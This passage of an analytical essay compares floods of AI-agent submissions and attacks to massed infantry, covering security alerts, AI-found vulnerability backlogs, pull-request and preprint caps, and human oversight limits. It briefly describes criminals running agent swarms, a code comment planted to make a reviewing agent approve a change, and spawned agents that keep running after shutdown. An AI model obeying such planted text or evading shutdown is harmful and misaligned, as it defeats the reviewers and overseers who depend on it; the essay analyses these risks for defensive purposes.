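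Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, relied on speed. In one operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let their holder into an account without a password. The tokens belonged to more than 40 organisations, and copying them took about 34 hours, or roughly one minute per set. In another intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A SOC that took a day to reach the relevant alert would have been too late, even if it had no other alerts to review.

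The closest thing to a human wave came from a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations. At least two of its operators were undergraduates. The group used what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided work among many others running in parallel. It copied student records from an education-technology company, entered a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic does not suggest that the victims' analysts had too many alerts to read.

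In these four operations, the attackers gained mainly from speed, persistence and the ability to attack many targets with few people. They did not need to exhaust the analysts. But the evidence is seriously biased because it all comes from Anthropic, which can report only campaigns that used its own models and that it caught. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases. Another group that successfully used a flood of alerts, or that went unnoticed, would not appear here.

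### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

Responders also have to fix the flaws that intruders use, and AI has made flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they can find weaknesses in important software before attackers do. Within about a month, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

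Outsiders can best follow the open-source software part because Anthropic publishes a running count. Openwall (2026) recorded the early figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
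| Reported flaws known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers fixed about three a day over this period, while Anthropic reported about 21. If reports stopped and maintainers continued at the same pace, they would need nearly four years to fix the rest. This estimate is rough because many reports were recent, Anthropic may not know of every fix, and maintainers may reasonably decide that some flaws are not worth fixing. The November total also leaves out duplicates that earlier totals included (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), so the true number without a fix in May was probably a little lower.

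In May, Anthropic said a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to fix on average. But by then maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them, so the average probably left out the slowest cases. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them added between September and November, while the number of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The figure of 629 is the better measure of repair because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, but on either count most of the repair work remains.

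Much of the backlog forms before maintainers see any reports. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, or 17%, and found 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic calls this human checking the rate-limiting step, and it has confirmed further flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. It also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because they had asked for them. This reduces the backlog at the outside firms but gives maintainers more to check themselves.

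Severity ratings give maintainers only limited help in deciding what to fix first when nearly all reports are rated high or critical. KIberblick mentions an analysis in which Claude gave those ratings to 91.5% of findings, while maintainers gave them to 51.3%.

Repair goes faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic tool on their own software patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Careful checking may help too. KIberblick's small search programme verifies each flaw and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is about eight reports per project, almost the same as Anthropic's average of seven or eight, so the number of reports from one sender cannot explain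 the whole difference in repair rates. Maintainers of the most widely used projects may be receiving far more reports from other senders.

Górny (2026), who packages software for Gentoo, a version of Linux, describes this load in *The next circle of security hell*. When a component's maintainers cannot keep up, the people whose software depends on it take on more of the work.

Fixing software flaws slowly is becoming more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that keeping a flaw's details secret protects users less than it did, because AI agents can turn public clues into a working attack. The Chinese-speaking group's agents produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month, and an attacker may need only one that nobody has fixed. Well-meaning researchers have already sent maintainers more reports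 than they can handle, so attackers don't have to flood them. But attackers have so far shown little sign of exploiting the flaws that Anthropic has made public. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it traced to the company.

### Stopping an intrusion without judging every event

Responders can often contain an intrusion before anyone has fixed the underlying flaw, and they don't need to examine its events one by one. Each event comes from an account, computer or network address, and responders can cut that source off with a single decision. Suppose a swarm of agents issues commands through five stolen accounts. Once responders have identified the accounts, they can stop all the commands by disabling those five logins, whether the swarm issues 10,000 commands or 20,000.

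An intrusion at the Illinois research centre in November 2021 shows how this works, although Yang and colleagues do not suggest that AI was involved. An attacker got into a server through a badly configured database, downloaded three files to it, and used it to search for other victims and try to log in to them. The server set off 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 concerned login attempts. Analysts dealt with the source of all the alerts at once by blocking all traffic to and from the server.

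The burst of activity helped the defenders in this case. The attacker's own address had set off only one alert, so the SOC might have missed the break-in without the server's later activity. Of the 11 successful attacks in the four years of data, four could not be detected from the network alerts.

Blocking a source can also be automatic, as it was with the centre's router. Automatic blocking may be the only response fast enough against an attacker who can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours. But a mistaken block can also do harm. The centre's network served more than 17,000 researchers and other users, and cutting off a shared server would have interrupted legitimate work.

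An attack becomes harder to contain as it spreads across more accounts and organisations. No single responder could have cancelled the tokens that the ShinyHunters affiliates took from more than 40 organisations. Attackers also use stolen access to create new logins, so changing the stolen password may not remove them. Some attackers used AI services through keys stolen from paying customers, so their activity looked like the customer's. One key remained in use for about three weeks.

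An attacker can also open many accounts. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an operation to copy Claude's answers to train a rival model. Anthropic says people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba ran it through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, peaking at nearly three million exchanges a day. Banning accounts takes far fewer decisions than judging exchanges, but 3,500 is still a lot of decisions unless investigators can find a trait the accounts share and ban them together.

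Responders also need to find out how the intruder got in, or the intruder can return and set off the same alerts again. Yang and colleagues found that the SOC detected 66% of successful attacks on the day they happened, but investigations took 53 days on average. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of the alerts they examined at an internet company recurred frequently, some for more than a week, which suggests that earlier investigations had stopped too soon.

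## Where does the comparison with massed infantry fail?

Infantry charging a trench keep advancing if the defenders stop firing, whereas pull requests stay unmerged if a software project's maintainers all go on holiday. This difference strongly favours reviewers. Other differences favour whoever sends the items. Many of the items are also worth having, which has no real military counterpart.

| | Massed infantry | Many AI agents | Whom the difference favours |
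|---|---|---|---|
| If the defenders pause | The attackers advance | Items can wait | Reviewers |
| Defence against a whole group | Area fire hits some at random | One rule can cover every item of a kind | Reviewers |
| Equipment | Often unequal | Both sides can use agents | Mostly reviewers |
| Visibility | A crowd is easy to see | High volume is often easy to notice | Reviewers |
| After being stopped | Dead, wounded or driven back | Free to try again | Senders |
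| Defenders' rate | Falls if ammunition or nerve runs out | Falls as reviewers tire | Senders |
| Needed for success | Usually many men | Sometimes one item | Senders |
| Cost of stopping one | Ammunition | Possibly the loss of useful work | Depends on the item |

### Stopping the clock

A system fails closed if it blocks everything when its checks stop working, as when a crashed firewall cuts off all traffic. It fails open if it lets everything through. In review, an item that nobody has examined has no effect under a fail-closed rule but takes effect under a fail-open one.

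The five reviewers in the earlier example can handle 60 items a day and catch 90% of the harmful ones among them. A tenth of the items that arrive are harmful. This time, the reviewers refuse to work faster.

| Items arriving in a day | Harmful items that take effect, fail closed | Useful items left waiting, fail closed | Harmful items that take effect, fail open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
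| 80 | 0.6 | 18 | 2.6 |
| 600 | 0.6 | 486 | 54.6 |

Under the fail-closed rule, a tenfold increase in items does not increase the number of harmful ones that get through. In the infantry formula, r × d / v, this is like letting the defenders widen the open ground, d, whenever too many attackers appear, and letting them go home at night and return rested.

A company can apply the same idea to its own agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load rises above that limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

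Pausing works only for actions that wait for approval, though. The same framework describes a failure in which someone shuts down an agent that has started others, and the others keep running unnoticed. It suggests passing the shutdown signal to every agent and giving each one a time limit. Security alerts are harder still, because the intrusion they report may already be under way, and it won't stop when the analyst stops reading.

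### One rule for a whole class of items

A reviewer does not have to judge every item separately. A maintainer can close all pull requests from strangers or require every change to pass a set of tests. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Quality* that agents produce too much code for anyone to read, so more of the checking has to come from tests and fixed constraints applied to every proposal. Osmani still reads code, but deliberately chooses where to rely on constraints instead.

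Such a rule works like area fire, because it stops the same share of harmful items however many arrive. A larger volume cannot saturate it as long as there is enough computing power to run it, but more harmful items get through. If the rule stops 95%, 5 out of 100 get through, and 500 out of 10,000. To let through only 5 out of 10,000, it would have to stop 99.95%.

The number of useful items wrongly refused grows too. If the rule refuses 2% of useful items, it refuses 18 out of 900 and 1,800 out of 90,000. Someone has to deal with the complaints or accept the loss of those items.

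Many organisations use a rule to settle the easy cases and escalate the rest to people. If the rule settles 90% of items, the five reviewers can cope with 600 arrivals a day instead of 60. But the number of escalated items still grows in proportion to arrivals, so at 1,200 arrivals a day, 120 reach the reviewers, twice as many as they can handle.

A fixed rule also differs from artillery because it gives the same answer to the same item every time. Shells hit people more or less at random, so sending more men gets more of them across, but sending a thousand copies of an item the rule refuses gets none through. This helps reviewers against repetitive floods. But if the rule has a gap, every copy of an item that fits the gap will pass, so a rule that stopped 95% of past items may stop none of the future ones.

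### Using agents to review agents

Reviewers can start agents of their own, whereas defenders in a trench usually could not match the attackers' main advantage, a large supply of men. Osmani reports in *Agentic Code Review* that GitHub's Copilot has carried out more than 60 million code reviews, a tenfold increase in under a year, and that more than one in five reviews on the platform now involves an agent.

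Using agents to review code removes much of the difference in speed, but it also creates a weakness that human reviewers do not have. A pull request can contain text that misleads the agent reading it, such as a code comment telling it to approve the change. Monperrus wants agents to take over most review, but says in *The End of Code Review* that no defence fully solves this problem. Agents built on similar models may also share blind spots, so the reviewing agent could miss the same mistake as the agent that wrote the code.

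### Does a large flood give itself away?

Volume often reveals an attacker. Sustained activity exposed the 2025 spying campaign to Anthropic, and a burst of login attempts helped the Illinois research centre find a compromised server. Reviewers can also deal with many repetitive items in one decision.

The maintainers of a popular project can easily see when an unintended flood of changes has overloaded them, but that does not help them decide which changes to refuse. The changes come from many separate contributors and may have nothing in common.

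### Refused items can come back

An infantry attack uses up its attackers until too few are left to continue. Refusing an AI agent's submission doesn't use up the agent, so its user can send the same item again, change it, or try another institution for little more than the cost of computing time.

Returning items also add to the load. Suppose reviewers refuse 80% of what they read, half of the refused items come back, and each return needs a full review with the same chance of refusal. The average new item then needs

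1/(1 − 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 1.67 reviews.

A team that can do 60 reviews a day can therefore keep up with only 36 new items a day. If 90% of refused items came back, it could keep up with about 17. These figures are probably too low where good records exist, because a reviewer who recognises a returning item may need less time for it. They are more realistic for journals, where a refused paper often goes to different referees who don't know about the earlier refusal.

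### Tired reviewers

Soldiers defending a trench can also falter, so this difference is one of degree. But a human wave is over in minutes, whereas agents can keep flooding a reviewer with requests for months, and the reviewer's skills may decline over that time.

Unlike a defender who misses a soldier, a person who approves an agent's bad action may also make later agents harder to stop. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which developers use people's responses to train later models. If tired users approve bad actions, those approvals could teach the next model that such actions are acceptable.

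A fail-closed rule lets reviewers rest, which removes one cause of fatigue, but they may still approve things carelessly when they return to a long queue.

### How many items have to get through?

In the first infantry example, 300 of the 500 men arrived. One man arriving alone would normally have achieved very little, although infiltrators in Ukraine have shown that a few men can matter. An AI agent, by contrast, can delete a company's database with a single harmful command.

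The mathematics changes when one success is enough. Suppose each harmful item has one chance in a thousand of getting past the reviewers, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n items gets through is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

Reviewers who stop 99.9% of harmful items would be excellent by most standards, but the chance that they miss at least one is about 10% with 100 harmful items, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. This calculation exaggerates the danger if many of the items are similar, because similar items tend to pass or fail together.

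A single item can also have a large effect on its own. Naito gives the example of a 2020 medical paper based on data that nobody could verify. The paper led the World Health Organization to pause the hydroxychloroquine part of a major trial, and the journal later retracted the paper.

The damage a single item can do depends partly on what it is allowed to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that effective human control does not require people to review every action. Designers can limit what an agent can do without further authorisation, so that people examine the decisions with the greatest potential impact. A careless approval does much less damage if it lets an agent edit only a test copy of a database.

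### When refusal does the damage

Unlike defenders stopping an attacking soldier, reviewers who refuse a pull request or a vulnerability report might be turning away something useful. Most of the claims in curl's November scan, for example, pointed to something that needed fixing.

Extra output is not always so valuable. Osmani cites data from GitClear, which analyses software development, showing that developers who use AI produce roughly four times as much code but deliver only about a tenth more value. Even some of that gain may be because stronger developers are more likely to use AI. If the figures are right, a project could refuse most of the extra code and lose little, but a maintainer would have to read it to find out which part was worth keeping.

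So a fail-closed rule keeps out harmful items but also delays useful ones. In the example with 600 arrivals, it kept out 54 unexamined harmful items a day and left 486 useful ones waiting. Security engineers use the term "denial of service" for an attack that overloads a service until it is unusable. Here the flood stops reviewers from doing their job for everyone else, even though it has not got past them, so the institution is more like a town under siege than an overrun trench. If the sender's aim was to obstruct the institution, the fail-closed rule lets the attack succeed.

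Some items cannot wait long for review. Ronacher (2026) noted in *The Final Bottleneck* that OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. After a while, many pull requests no longer fit the current code, and their creators may have lost interest in updating them. Delaying these requests indefinitely therefore has the same effect as rejecting them without explanation.

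In courts and patent offices, delay can also break the law. Naito notes that an international agreement on intellectual property forbids unwarranted delays in granting rights, and that people are entitled to a fair hearing within a reasonable time. A court that takes five years to consider an urgent request for protection has failed the person who made it, even if it reviews the request carefully.

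Naito replies that a right to submit something does not include a right to immediate processing. Hospitals accept every patient but treat the most urgent first. This is a good defence of making less urgent items wait, but it does not justify a queue that grows forever. Naito also proves that capping reviewers' hours limits their work but not the backlog. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and the hours stay the same, the share of items reviewed must fall towards zero. At 30% growth a year, a team that can review everything today could review only 27% of new items after five years and 7% after ten.

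### Why institutions drift towards failing open

The choice between the two rules depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. On the day when 80 items arrived, the reviewers could not reach 20 of them, of which 18 were useful and two were harmful. Letting all 20 through does less damage than holding them back if one harmful item does less than nine times as much damage as delaying a useful one. If only one item in a hundred were harmful, the threshold would be 99 times. Failing open therefore looks more reasonable when harmful items are rarer, but an institution may underestimate how common they are because it never examined the items it let through.

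Delays are also easier to see than misses, so a manager who responds to complaints will tend to loosen the rule.

Companies have a further reason to do so. They use agents to save labour, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) observes that too much oversight reduces that benefit. A company that makes its agents wait for a person can pay for the agents and still lose time to the delay. As described earlier, most Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands.

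Some organisations do fail closed before an agent starts work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that many agent projects never get past the experimental stage, because risk assessors will not approve a system whose possible actions they cannot list. Projects usually get approval by restricting the agent to a narrow set of actions. This keeps the risk small but rules out many of the uses that made agents attractive.

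Laws that require human oversight may not prevent reviewers from being overwhelmed. Naito notes that such laws specify what reviewers must do, but not how their capacity should keep up with a growing load. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that the oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act poorly suit systems designed to work largely without people. The EU has also postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

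Deadlines can take away reviewers' choice to put off a report. Security researchers typically give software maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public, according to Tech Brew. Anthropic also reports flaws privately and gives maintainers time to release a fix before it publishes the details. The deadline still applies if a maintainer does not read the report. At the average rates from May to November 2026, maintainers would receive some 1,900 reports from Anthropic in 90 days and complete fewer than 300 fixes.

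Without the deadline, a company could leave its customers exposed indefinitely. Publication may also do less harm than one might expect from these numbers. CyberScoop reported VulnCheck's finding that, in the first half of 2026, attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws found by AI than other flaws disclosed in the same period. They were no less likely either, so more unfixed flaws still give attackers more opportunities.

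### Does the need for accountability set a ceiling?

The whole comparison seems to fail if reviewers can add agents as freely as the other side can, because they need never run out of capacity. The best reply is that somebody has to be accountable for the decision and an agent cannot be, so everything would still have to pass through a limited number of people, however many agents took part.

Naito developed this argument in *The Supervision Paradox*. The law holds people and companies liable for what AI produces, people can examine only so much in a day, and economic pressure keeps increasing the output. Naito concludes that as AI becomes more capable, organisations will have to give it less autonomy in work where mistakes cause large losses. Naito argues that AI reviewers do not remove the limit, because each reviewer must itself be checked, and a person must do the final check.

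More accurate review may not make up for a rise in volume. Naito imagines an agency that receives three times as many applications after AI makes them easier to write, while better screening halves its error rate. The agency then approves one and a half times as many harmful applications as before.

Ronacher reaches a similar conclusion about software. He thinks machines should first review machine-written code, so that people see only code that has passed the toughest automatic check available. But he says review "cannot really be automated", because people who are responsible for code need to understand it. The developer who writes the blog Adventures in Nodeland agrees. He can use AI to work faster, but he is still responsible for security flaws in software he has shipped.

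Monperrus accepts that people are slow but draws the opposite conclusion. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". He argues that a person who has to review everything agents write will soon approve whatever looks right, so their approval provides no real assurance. He proposes that agents do the routine reviewing. People would approve a summary of what the agents agreed on, and step in only when the agents were uncertain or a change was especially risky. A named person would still approve code where the law requires it.

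On accountability, Monperrus points to automatic tests that already block or allow new versions of software. Nobody signs each test result, yet the company remains responsible for the product. This is a strong point because a person can be accountable for an item without having examined it, and Naito's argument tends to join the two. Ronacher himself gives the example of cloth. Once factories replaced individual weavers, the factory as a whole answered for a bad piece and replaced it. He wonders whether responsibility for software might move in the same way, although he does not see how.

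Accountable people do not always check the work either. Naito describes an American case in which a lawyer's filing cited court decisions that did not exist. Both the lawyer and the trial judge were accountable, but neither caught the error. The judge issued an order that relied on the invented decisions, and an appeal court later overturned it.

The factory model, though, works only when the company can replace a faulty product or pay for the damage, and has enough money to do so. It does not work for someone who has lost a court case or received the wrong medical treatment. A litigant is also entitled to a judge's decision, which a well-tested process would not provide. Naito is right that there is a ceiling in such cases.

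Even in ordinary software, Monperrus's proposal raises the number of changes a team can handle but doesn't remove the limit. Suppose agents settle 95% of changes and people review the other 5%. A team that can review 60 changes a day could then handle 1,200. If the number of changes doubled every year, a team that had just been keeping up would reach the new limit in a little over four years. After that, the agents would have to pass an ever smaller share of changes to people, which is safe only if they keep getting better at recognising which changes need a person.

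Monperrus's argument also depends on how well agents find defects compared with people, and on whether an agent can reliably find mistakes in another agent's code. He lists both as questions for future research. But he cites a Microsoft study that concluded that human code reviews rarely find deep bugs. If that is typical, mandatory human review severely limits how much code can be accepted while providing fairly little protection.

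The accountability argument therefore holds for decisions that a particular person has to make and for irreparable harm. For most other work, it shows only that somebody must answer for the system, which takes much less of reviewers' time.

### When the comparison does hold

A mass of agents can overwhelm reviewers roughly as infantry can overwhelm a trench when four conditions all hold: anyone can submit items, producing an item requires very little effort, checking one requires a lot, and unchecked items take effect by default or after a deadline.

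| Setting | Can anyone submit? | Are items cheap? | Are checks costly? | Do items take effect without review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions that set off security alerts | In effect, yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless software blocks them |
| Vulnerability reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | The flaw may become public after a deadline |
| Pull requests | Usually | Yes | Yes | No |
| Court filings | Mostly | Increasingly | Yes | No, but a decision is due in reasonable time |
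| A company's own agents | No | Yes | Often | Depends on the settings |

Each condition matters because without it, reviewers can avoid being overwhelmed. If the institution controls who can submit, it can reduce the volume at the source. If each item takes the sender as much effort as it takes the reviewer, a sender needs resources similar to the institution's to overload it. If a program can check items easily and reliably, volume hardly matters. If nothing takes effect without approval, excess items wait in a queue.

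Pull requests meet three of the conditions, so maintainers suffer long backlogs and exhaustion even though they can keep every unread change out of their code. If they start approving changes without reading them, they lose this protection, and the fourth condition then holds in practice regardless of the project's rules.

Vulnerability reports come closer to meeting all four, although the danger comes from the flaw rather than the report. A maintainer who judges every report correctly can still run out of time to write the fixes.

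A company that runs its own agents should be the safest of these, because it decides how many to start and what they may do without asking. But it gives up that advantage if it sets agents to proceed whenever nobody answers a request within ten minutes. Agents then act without review whenever reviewers are too busy to answer in time, and starting more agents keeps reviewers busy for longer.

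## Do limits on submissions relieve reviewers, and who bears the cost?

A company whose agents produce too much for its reviewers can run fewer agents. A journal or free software project can't control how many agents strangers run, but it can limit what it accepts for review. These admission limits reduce V, the volume in the earlier capacity formula. If they also slow V's growth, they can give an institution far more time than hiring would.

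The effort of writing used to limit how much people sent. Roughly speaking, someone will send an item if

pR > c,

where p is the chance that it succeeds, R is what success is worth to the sender, and c is the cost of preparing and sending it. Suppose a bug report has a 2% chance of earning $500, which makes it worth $10 on average. Few people would spend a day writing it. If an agent can write it for $1, though, it is worth sending, and so are a hundred more like it.

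| Limit | What changes for the sender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per person | Has to choose which items to send | More people, or more accounts, can still fill the queue |
| Fee | Each item has to be worth the price | Excludes people with little money |
| Refundable deposit | Bad items cost more than good ones | Somebody has to decide who gets the money back |
| No reward | Has less to gain | Careful senders may leave too |
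| Verified identity or vouching | Cannot easily return under a new name | Newcomers may wait or know nobody who can vouch |
| Waiting time | Pays in hours | Rich senders can hire others to wait |
| Sender pays for tests | Bears the computing cost | Reviewers still have to read the item |
| Closed intake | Gains nothing by sending | Useful items are lost |

A $10 fee would make the report in the example unprofitable, but a careful researcher would have to pay it too. A $10 deposit that the project returns for every real flaw would fall more heavily on the careless sender, who would lose $9.80 per report on average, while a researcher who is right half the time would lose $5. But reviewers would have to read each report before the project could return the deposit, so a deposit saves them time only if it discourages people from submitting.

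Naito objects to both because some senders are much richer than others. A price high enough to restrain a wealthy company would shut out many individuals. Removing the reward avoids this problem, but curl's experience after ending its bounty suggests that money is not the only thing people hope to gain.

### Apache DataFusion

Apache DataFusion is a free program that other software uses to search and analyse data. Lamb (2026), who helps maintain the project, describes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* what happened when agents made it easy to contribute. Open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request more than tripled between June and October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb thinks most of these contributors meant well.

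The project limited contributors without write access (permission to change the code directly) to three open pull requests at a time. Lamb says this makes people choose the changes that matter most to them and explain why, which helps him decide where to spend his time. He and his colleagues also began to close pull requests much sooner when the author ignored their comments or replied with unedited text from an agent.

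The maintainers also moved the automatic tests that every pull request has to pass. These used to run on computing capacity provided through the Apache Software Foundation, and on some days in the autumn they took more than seven hours to start. They now run in each contributor's own copy of the project and use the contributor's computing allowance. The wait fell to minutes after the move.

The number of open pull requests was still climbing on 1 December. Moving the tests had saved machine time, but someone still had to read the code. The limit of three per person could not stop the growth either, since 167 people at the limit are enough to fill a queue of 500. The queue might have grown faster without the limit, but there is no comparable project without one to compare it with.

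Lamb may have gained more by making contributors do extra work on each change. He now asks for revisions far more often, even when someone else has already approved the code. In one case, a contributor cut more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 that were easy to follow. This lowers L, the time each item takes to review, for whoever reads the final version, but getting to that version took several rounds of comments.

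### Two papers a month at arXiv

arXiv tried several other limits before it adopted a cap. As Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media, it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to find an existing author who would endorse them, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work.

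Submissions to arXiv still rose, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, about twice the September 2024 figure, and led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Since 1 October, arXiv has allowed each person to submit up to two new papers per calendar month and have up to three in progress at once. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

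The preprint server received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Average growth over the previous two years had been about 2.8% a month. Submissions therefore did not visibly slow in the first month of the author cap, although a single month is weak evidence.

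The cap might still have helped the moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Other people's papers can then wait for days or weeks. If the cap mainly removes such papers, moderators could have less work even while the monthly total rises, so the total alone doesn't show whether the cap helped them.

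The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the rule counts only the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can get around it by taking turns. arXiv could count every author instead, but members of a large scientific collaboration might then reach their limit in a few days through papers they had barely worked on.

### Five papers and a video at STOC

No author may appear on more than five submissions to the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the conference received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and could reasonably expect 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC has since listed 1,665 submissions.

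A limit of five affects only people who would otherwise have put their names on six or more papers, and there may have been few of them. STOC's submissions rose by about 108%, more than at two related conferences, SODA (50%) and ITCS (66%). But both had already counted their submissions when STOC published its reasons, and AI tools were improving quickly, so STOC might have received even more papers without the limit.

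STOC also takes up authors' time by requiring a video of 20 to 30 minutes for each paper, in which at least one author appears and explains the work. It treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, according to its *Author Video Instructions*. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos come to nearly 700 hours. Reviewers do not have to watch any of them, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor.

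The video is a cleverer barrier than a fee because the effort it takes depends on the sender. Someone who understands a proof can explain it with little preparation, while someone who got it from an agent has to learn it first. The video may also count against a good researcher who speaks badly on camera or struggles with English. Authors can ask the chair for an exemption from any of the new rules (STOC).

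A conference that protects its own reviewers can easily add to the load elsewhere, and one of STOC's rules may have done this to arXiv. Every STOC paper had to be submitted to arXiv before the conference's deadline of 2 November. arXiv received 1,789 more papers in October than in September, an increase slightly larger than the whole STOC list. The rule probably explains only part of this rise, because many authors would have posted their papers there anyway, and some posted them before October or in the first two days of November.

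### Why a cap per person leaks

Suppose 950 people send one paper a month and 50 people send 20 each, for a total of 1,950. A monthly cap of two papers per account reduces the total to 1,050. If the number of senders then doubles, the total rises to 2,100, which is more than before the cap. If each of the 50 prolific senders instead uses ten accounts, the total returns to 1,950 with no new senders.

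Verified identity stops people from using extra accounts to get around a cap, but it doesn't limit the number of new people submitting. A cap therefore works best when submissions grow because each person is sending more, which Boboris says is happening at repositories like arXiv. At DataFusion, much of the growth came from new contributors, so a cap would probably help less.

The best data on this come from Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*. They searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop" (a common word for careless AI-generated work) or a similar word in the title or label. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. No month had more than five until the late summer of 2025, but May 2026 had 342. The true numbers must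 be higher, since many maintainers use other labels or none.

These 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 people, most of whom sent just one. If GitHub had limited each person to one pull request in two years across all these projects, 1,074 would still have arrived, a cut of only 40%. A limit of three at a time would have stopped far fewer.

A limit on *open* items also means that every refusal makes room for a new item. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers closed half of the rejected pull requests within about six hours. At that speed, someone with three slots could send 12 a day. But in a project that takes months to answer, a serious contributor with three good changes waiting could not send a fourth. A monthly cap like arXiv's avoids both problems, but it doesn't adjust to how busy reviewers are.

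An institution can instead fix the number of items it reviews and choose them at random, which keeps the load within capacity however many are submitted. But if every item has an equal chance, a sender with 100 of the 600 entries would win about ten of 60 places, so sending more still helps. To prevent this, the institution has to draw among people, with one entry each, which again requires it to know who they are.

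### Projects that close the door

Some institutions have stopped accepting certain kinds of submissions. SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, turned away most papers on AI topics for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says this was meant to relieve the moderators, give them time to write a policy, and encourage authors to distribute their work in other ways. If authors post their papers elsewhere, other moderators may have to deal with them.

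Raskin and colleagues report that GitHub has announced several features that let projects limit outside contributions, and that Codeberg, a smaller hosting site, has banned AI-generated contributions in its terms of service. A ban is hard to enforce when contributors do not disclose their AI use. They disclosed it from the start in only 13.9% of the flagged pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.

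Other projects refuse all outside code, regardless of who wrote it. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) names two, Flue and tldraw. Flue, a toolkit for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into a bug report or a discussion. If the maintainers like the idea, their own agents can write the code.

This policy gives up less than it seems to. When code took days to write, a finished change was a valuable contribution. Now that an agent can write it in minutes, the valuable part may be the report that something is broken or that a user needs a feature, and Flue still accepts those reports. The maintainers also know how their own agents have performed, which they cannot know about a stranger's. But they still have to read reports and discussions, and people who used to learn by having their code reviewed lose that chance.

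### Who gets turned away, and are they told why?

Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests. Raskin and colleagues say that most received no explanation, but by their own count only 439, or about a quarter, had no stated reason. Of those, 339 were in two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and a Python tool called Click. In the other 74 projects, about one in ten went unexplained.

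Many of the stated reasons were concrete. Maintainers cited the project's AI policy 141 times, changes that made no sense 122 times, and duplicates of other open requests 76 times. A contributor can learn from such a reply or dispute it. That is harder in the 117 cases where the maintainer said only that the work looked AI-generated, and in the 82 where the maintainer judged it by the contributor's profile, for example because a new account had sent several changes in a short time.

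Inexperienced people also write clumsy code and misread a project's needs, so some of those turned away may have been beginners who used no AI. Contributors protested in only 4.1% of cases, which Raskin and colleagues take as some reassurance that maintainers were usually right. That reassurance is weak, because a beginner whose first contribution is labelled "slop" may leave without protesting, and many of the people whose agents did the work may never have looked at the response.

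Asking for evidence of effort would not have filtered out many of these pull requests either, because two-thirds of them had a link to an existing problem report, the kind of link careful contributors include.

### Naito's load score and waiting time

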